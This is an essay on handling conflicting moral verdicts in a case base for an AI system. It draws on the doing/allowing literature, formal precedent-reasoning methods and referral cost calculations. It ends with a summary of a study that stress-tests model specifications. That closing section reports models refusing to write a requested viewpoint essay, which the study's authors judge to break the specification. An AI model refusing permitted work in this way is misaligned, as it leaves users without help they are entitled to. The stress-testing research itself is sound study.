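There are several replies to Kagan. According to *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, the additive picture makes sense of the feeling, when we deliberate, that considerations pull in different directions. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that whether values add up is a substantive question only where the parts can exist on their own, as a tabletop can without a table. Redness can't, because nothing is red without being some particular shade, and features of acts look more like redness. Also, any pattern of results in a four-cell table can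 be written as a sum if the combination of the two features gets its own entry.

For a moral case base, the most useful reply is to vary the setting as well as the feature. The four-version design tests whether effects add up by comparing the effect of timing in the top row with its effect in the bottom row. A gap in one setting shows that labellers sometimes respond to the feature. The absence of a gap is little evidence about other settings, so the maintainers should test imminence under {H, A, P} and {H, P, S} before using it there.

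A pair can also fail because the cases differ in more than the writer intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Scott Hill's objection that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith did not have the option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

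A strong feature sometimes hides the effect of a weaker one. Richard Trammell compared this to adding green persimmon juice to two wines, after which nobody could taste the difference between them. The greed of Smith and Jones may have the same effect. In a survey, this would show up as 99% of labellers answering "wrong" to both versions, which leaves no room for a difference between their ratings.

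A different question may reveal a distinction that yes-or-no verdicts don't show. Frances Kamm asks whether it would be permissible to kill each man if that could bring the child back, and thinks it would be for Smith but not for Jones. Warren Quinn argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The maintainers could follow Quinn and ask how severe a harm would have to be before the disclosure became permissible. If the answers differ between tonight and next spring, timing matters to the labellers even in stories where their verdicts agree.

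### Features that change direction

According to Kagan's objection, a feature may matter in one case and not in another. Moral particularists go further and hold that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The secrets system treats an authority's request (A) as a reason to reveal information. That seems right when the police are looking for a kidnapped child, but when a secret police force wants to find a dissident, its request is a reason to keep quiet.

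The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, discusses a subtler example in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*. Derek Parfit held that inequality is a bad feature of an outcome, but that it doesn't make an outcome worse if it arises only because extra people exist, with lives worth living, and nobody else is affected. Dancy asks how both claims could be true. If how a feature came about can affect how bad it is, a list that records only whether inequality is present is incomplete, and the significance of anything added to the list may also depend on further facts.

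Generalists think such reversals come from crude descriptions. Horty and Bench-Capon would treat the combination that produces the reversal as a separate factor. Another option is to replace A with something like "a legitimate authority asks for a legitimate purpose", which seems to always favour disclosure.

Both repairs have problems. With 26 factors there are 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, too many to record without overfitting. The word "legitimate" is also suspect, because a coder may have to decide whether the disclosure is right before filling in the entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if "killing" simply means a worse way of being involved in a death, it is trivially true that killing is worse than letting die. Recording whether a court has approved the request avoids this circularity, but some courts approve requests that are seriously wrong.

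Particularists may be right that no finite list covers every possible case. A system for a narrow area doesn't need such a list, and the success of IBP suggests that a short one can work well. The maintainers can also look for reversals in their own data. With five yes-or-no features, they can check which way A counts in each of the 16 combinations of the other four, as long as each combination has enough cases. If A changes direction in some combination, they should reread those accounts before trusting any rule that uses A. If every new batch of cases brings another reversal, the particularist has a strong argument against relying on a list of factors in that area.

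### Influence and relevance

A feature can pass all of these tests and still not belong in the system, because matched pairs measure what influences labellers, not whether it is morally significant. Similarly, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* says that intuitions about killing and letting die can establish at most that many people treat the distinction as morally significant.

Some influences on labels are plainly suspect. In studies described earlier, people gave a woman crossing the road more benefit of the doubt than a man, and judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often than others. In the secrets system, labellers might permit 75% of disclosures that protect a doctor but only 45% of those that protect a homeless man. The gap could appear in new cases and in matched stories, and remain after any correction for multiple attempts. Adding "the person in danger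 has a respected job" as a factor would then improve the system's predictions, but it would also build the prejudice into its decisions.

Leaving out the threatened person's job isn't enough, because another feature may take over its effect. If the system later records whether the person owns a home, home ownership will start to predict "permissible". It is better to correct the verdicts. The maintainers can remove the job from the accounts and collect new judgments. They can also include the job when fitting the model, so that other features don't pick up its effect, and then enter the same job for every new case.

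To tell a principle from a prejudice, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* asks for a justification that connects the distinction to more basic moral ideas. An obvious justification for counting imminence is that breaking a promise is a last resort, and when the harm is months away there is usually something else to try. If this is right, timing should stop mattering once the story rules out every alternative, as in the invented results above. The factor to record would then be the lack of an alternative, with imminence as a rough sign of it.

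Close analysis can make a distinction seem morally irrelevant. Jonathan Bennett argued that the difference between doing and allowing depends partly on how many of the movements open to a person would have led to the harm. He thought this number obviously had no moral significance. Most of his critics agreed, and concluded that he must have analysed the wrong distinction. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* suggests instead that the number may matter, because a demand to move in one specific way limits a person's freedom more than a demand to avoid a few movements.

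A justification also has to support the proposed distinction over other possible ones. Quinn defended stronger rights against being harmed by arguing that, without them, our bodies wouldn't really belong to us. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that we could divide rights in other ways, such as into those concerning the upper and lower halves of the body, and that his argument supported his own division no better than these. The maintainers can test any proposed factor the same way. For example, if the doctor's advantage is justified because respected people contribute more to society, then asking about tax payments is equally justified, and few labellers would accept that.

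### Who decides

People disagree about who should judge these justifications, and how. In the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, we compare our verdicts on cases with general principles and revise whichever we are less sure of until they fit. For the secrets, we would show labellers the principle "break a promise only when nothing else will work" alongside their verdicts that violate it, and ask which they want to keep. This lets them disown the influence of someone's job on their verdicts, which a survey of verdicts alone can't do. But thoughtful people who start from different convictions can reach different equilibria, and a group that shares a prejudice may find a principle to match it.

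Expert consensus is quicker, and GenEth uses it, learning only from verdicts on which ethicists agree. Experts are good at noticing circular definitions and badly matched pairs. But they may be no better than other people at weighing a promise against a harm, and their agreement may reflect shared training. Courts are also expert bodies, but they publish their reasons, and higher courts can correct their mistakes.

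Public deliberation gives a say to the people the system will affect. Participants hear the facts and arguments and question one another, so their conclusions can rest on more than a first reaction. But the outcome depends on who turns up and who speaks most, and groups can talk themselves into agreement. Deliberation is also expensive, so it makes sense only for distinctions that would change many decisions or how some group of people is treated.

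These methods can be combined. Ethicists could check that "nothing else will work" is clear and not circular, labellers could reconsider the verdicts it contradicts, and a public panel could review any factor that refers to what kind of person someone is. Sometimes a labeller will stand by two verdicts but be unable to say what separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in ordinary life also believe two judgments are correct without knowing how to reconcile them. The maintainers shouldn't press such a labeller for a difference, since the labeller might invent one that ends up in the system as a factor.

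## Deciding new cases while a conflict stands

People may keep bringing new secrets to the system while its maintainers investigate a conflict, so it needs a way to answer even when nobody knows why the earlier verdicts disagree. Judges have the same problem when rules and precedents don't settle a case. Caputo cites Hart's view that a court then has to balance the competing interests.

### Adding no new inconsistencies

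The standard reason model allows a decision only if it leaves the case base consistent, so it allows none when the case base is already inconsistent. Canavotto studies a more general rule, suggested by Horty, that a decision must not add new inconsistencies to the case base.

In the earlier example, case 1, {H, A, P}, has the verdict "permissible" because of H, and case 2, {H, P, S}, has the verdict "wrong" because of P. They conflict only because they rank H and P in opposite ways. A new case involves a secret with all four factors, {H, A, P, S}.

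| Verdict | Reason | Ranking it would add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | P | P above H and A together, which contradicts case 1 | Barred |
| "Wrong" | P and S | P and S together above H and A together | Allowed |
| "Permissible" | H | H above P and S together, which contradicts case 2 | Barred |
| "Permissible" | H and A | H and A together above P and S together | Allowed |

The promise alone can't justify "wrong", because it didn't in case 1, where an authority had also asked for the information. To choose "wrong", the labeller needs a reason that was absent from case 1, such as the intimacy of the information (S). To choose "permissible", the labeller needs a reason that was absent from case 2, such as the authority's request (A).

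An inconsistent case base can still settle some new cases. In one of Canavotto's examples, people claim to have moved their tax residence abroad, and their home country objects. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs B also had a permanent job abroad and had spent only one month there, but she had a foreign bank account too, and she won because of the job. These decisions conflict. Mr C has the same kind of job and the same short stay, but he also owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because his claim is weaker than Mr A's, which failed, and Mrs B's win doesn't help him, since she had no such house.

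To apply the rule, the maintainers can look for earlier cases that defeat or support a proposed decision. An earlier case defeats the decision if it went the other way and the reason for each decision was also present in the other case. An earlier case supports the decision if it had the same verdict, its reason is part of the reason for the proposed decision, and it contained all the opposing factors in the new case. Canavotto proves that the rule bars a decision exactly when some earlier case defeats it and none supports it.

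The rule therefore always allows at least one verdict. Suppose it barred both, even when each side used all its factors as the reason. Then some earlier "permissible" case would defeat "wrong". That case would contain all the new case's factors against disclosure, and the earlier case's reason would be present in the new case. Such a case supports "permissible", so the rule couldn't bar "permissible". The system is thus never required to give both verdicts. It must answer "permissible", must answer "wrong", or may choose between them.

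Unfortunately, both verdicts are allowed for a new {H, P} case, the kind that started the inquiry, because the case base already ranks H above P and P above H. For such cases, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters. Suppose all 240 "permissible" verdicts on the 400 secrets rested on the harm and all 160 "wrong" verdicts on the promise. "Permissible" would then have 160 defeaters and 240 supporters, and "wrong" would have the reverse, so the suggestion amounts to following the majority. She leaves open what to do when some of one side's possible reasons do better than the other side's and some do worse. She also leaves open which reason to record when several are allowed.

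If the system answers "permissible" for {H, A, P, S} because of H and A, and then stores its answer as a precedent, the rule bars "wrong" the next time those factors come up, even though nobody has learned anything more about the right answer. The maintainers should therefore store provisional answers separately from the labellers' verdicts.

### Rules that pick a winner

When precedents conflict, courts in the United States and elsewhere often follow the most recent decision of the highest court. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) turns this into a formal procedure. The procedure first removes decisions that don't bind the present court, decisions that a court has since overruled, and the present court's own decisions made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. From the rest, it picks the highest court's latest decision.

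They prove that the procedure gives a single answer if any binding precedent is left and no two of the highest court's decisions count as simultaneous. Decisions from the same week might count as simultaneous, since neither set of judges could have read the other's reasons. In that case, the procedure can return both outcomes.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example in which the defendant wins although four of the six relevant precedents favour the plaintiff. Two precedents are excluded because they came from courts with no binding authority, a third because the Supreme Court had overruled it, and a fourth because it had gone against a Supreme Court decision. Of the remaining two, the higher court's decision prevails, and it favoured the defendant.

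To use this procedure for moral verdicts, the maintainers could treat the labellers as a higher court whose verdicts bind the system. If all labellers had the same rank, the system would follow the most recent verdict. Suppose 60% of verdicts are "permissible" and they arrive in random order. If every {H, P} disclosure is really permissible, the system would be wrong 40% of the time. If disclosure is permissible only when the harm is imminent, and the harm is imminent in 62.5% of cases, the system would be wrong 47.5% of the time. Always following the majority verdict would never be wrong in the first case and would be wrong 37.5% of the time in the second.

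A date rule makes more sense when the standard has changed, for instance because the maintainers issued new instructions. A rank rule makes sense if a panel has studied some cases more carefully than the other labellers did. Neither rule helps when the facts of the cases differ, because even a recent or authoritative verdict about a distant harm is a poor guide to an imminent one.

The procedure can even classify correct verdicts as mistakes. If a court has to follow its own earlier decisions, a later contrary decision counts as *per incuriam* unless the court had the power to overrule itself. If the labellers were such a court, their first verdict on {H, P} would stand and every later contrary verdict would be an error by definition.

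Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, take a more cautious approach. They use defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. Their method finds the precedents most similar to the new case and accepts an outcome only if each of those against that outcome is outranked by an equally similar one in its favor. The ranking must be supplied separately, based for example on the level of the court or the importance of the values involved. Without a ranking, the method leaves a new case undecided when its closest precedents conflict. The paper is less clear about precedents with identical facts, and at one point says that the logic then proves both outcomes, which would also keep the conflict visible.

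Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, designed a method that can work with noisy case bases. It starts with a default answer and goes through cases in order, from the least detailed to the most. It keeps a case only if the cases kept so far predict the opposite outcome. In their example, the default is "not guilty", and two defendants who committed homicide have identical records but opposite verdicts. The method keeps the case with the guilty verdict, which contradicts the default, and drops the other.

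Paulino-Passos and Toni recognise that the records may have left something out, for example that the acquitted defendant was a minor. They assume nobody can correct this and the system has to cope. For the secrets, if the case base held only the 400 {H, P} cases and the default were "permissible", the method would keep "wrong", against the majority. It stores identical cases with the same verdict only once, so a single mistaken "wrong" could defeat 399 correct verdicts.

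The method does prevent the system's own answers from changing later ones. Using 32 public trade-secret cases, Paulino-Passos and Toni constructed two new disputes to test an older version of the program. It predicted a win for the plaintiff in the first and for the defendant in the second. When they added the first prediction to the case base, the second prediction switched to the plaintiff. A lawyer could have exploited this by choosing which dispute to bring first. In the new version the order doesn't matter, because the program adds a case only if the outcome differs from what it would have predicted, so it never adds its own predictions.

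| Method | Answer to a new {H, P} case | Does it hide a missing feature? |
|---|---|---|
| No new inconsistencies | Either verdict | Only if the system breaks the tie by counting |
| Highest rank, then latest date | The latest verdict from the highest-ranking labellers | Yes, because the other verdicts stop having any effect |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Undecided, unless some verdicts have priority | Only if someone assigns priorities |
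| Noise-tolerant reasoning | The verdict that contradicts the prediction so far | Yes, because it drops the other verdict |

Any of these methods is safer if the maintainers keep every original verdict and mark the system's answer as provisional.

### When to refer a case to a person

The system can also pass a case to someone who reads the full account. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that a feature is missing and how much time or money the referral takes.

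Suppose the conflict over {H, P} is either pure noise around a correct majority or the result of a missing feature. If it is noise, answering "permissible" is right every time. If imminence is the missing feature, the same answer is wrong for the 150 cases in 400 where the harm is distant, or 37.5%. Let h be the probability that a feature is missing. The chance of an error is then 0.375h. If a referral costs c times as much as an error, and the person always gets the answer right, the system should refer the case when

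0.375h > c.

For example, if a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should refer the case when h is above about 27%. If a referral is more than 37.5% as bad as an error, it is never worthwhile.

People make mistakes too, so a referral can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. If the person errs 10% of the time, the condition becomes 0.375h > c + 0.1. A majority of three such people errs 2.8% of the time if they judge independently, but using three people triples c. The table shows how high h must be to justify a referral.

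| Cost of asking one person, relative to an error | Person who never errs | One person who errs 10% of the time | Majority of three such people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 29% | 15% |
| 5% | 13% | 40% | 47% |
| 10% | 27% | 53% | 87% |
| 20% | 53% | 80% | Never |

Asking three people is better than asking one only when each referral costs less than about 3.6% of an error.

If repeat verdicts show two labellers agreeing as often as in the earlier example (328 of the 400 cases), and the maintainers have ruled out shared misreadings, h rises from 50% to nearly 100%. Asking one fallible person is then worthwhile whenever it costs less than about 27% of the cost of an error.

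A promising feature can reduce referrals even before it is tested. If the maintainers suspect that imminence matters, the system can first ask how soon the harm would happen. When the harm is imminent, the majority rule and the proposed rule both answer "permissible", so the case needs no referral. When the harm is distant, the two rules disagree, and the majority rule is wrong if imminence matters. If the person who receives the referrals is reliable, the system should refer these distant cases whenever the probability that imminence matters is greater than c. Referring only the distant cases avoids 62.5% of the referrals.

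The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If the system answers "permissible" by mistake, someone breaks a promise too early. If it answers "wrong" by mistake, someone may stay silent before a serious harm. Even if it is certain that imminence matters, "wrong" is the better default only if a wrongful disclosure is more than 1.67 times as bad as wrongful silence. If h is 50%, the disclosure has to be more than 4.3 times as bad.

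Referrals are also worth more than the formula suggests, because each one provides a new verdict that the person can explain. But if the labellers hold different standards, asking one person just applies that person's standard.

### Conflicting instructions in AI model specifications

Companies that develop language models write specifications, sometimes called constitutions, for how their models should behave. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that these documents often contain contradictions and gaps. The people and programs that rank a model's answers during training must then use their own judgement, so a conflict in the text can become a conflict in the training data.

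Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value, and they measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

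The researchers then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged each answer, and it failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each kind) | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
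| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In the last group, all five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Zhang and colleagues think these failures often point to a fault in the specification, because when models try very different answers and the instructions are clear, at least one answer should usually be acceptable. But at least one model passed in about 90% of the most divisive scenarios, so disagreement is more useful for choosing which instructions to check than for proving them faulty.

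The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall kappa was 0.42. In one example, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because it left out well-established science. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the specification and few to oversight.

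The faults they found resemble the causes of conflicting moral verdicts. Some principles contradict each other in particular cases. The instruction to assume good intentions favours answering a risky question that might come from a researcher, while the safety rules favour refusing. The request may not include who is asking and why, which would settle the matter. Other principles, such as taking an "objective point of view", leave room for different standards. Sometimes the specification isn't detailed enough to separate a good answer from a poor one. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused and only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the judges rated all the answers as compliant.

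When the instructions are unclear, each model family tends to resolve the conflict in favour of particular values. In the scenarios tested, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. A user who sees only the answer may not realise that the instructions also supported a different one.

Searching only for disagreement between models also misses faults that they all share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals broke the specification's instruction to present any point of view on request, although they fitted its instruction to be accurate.
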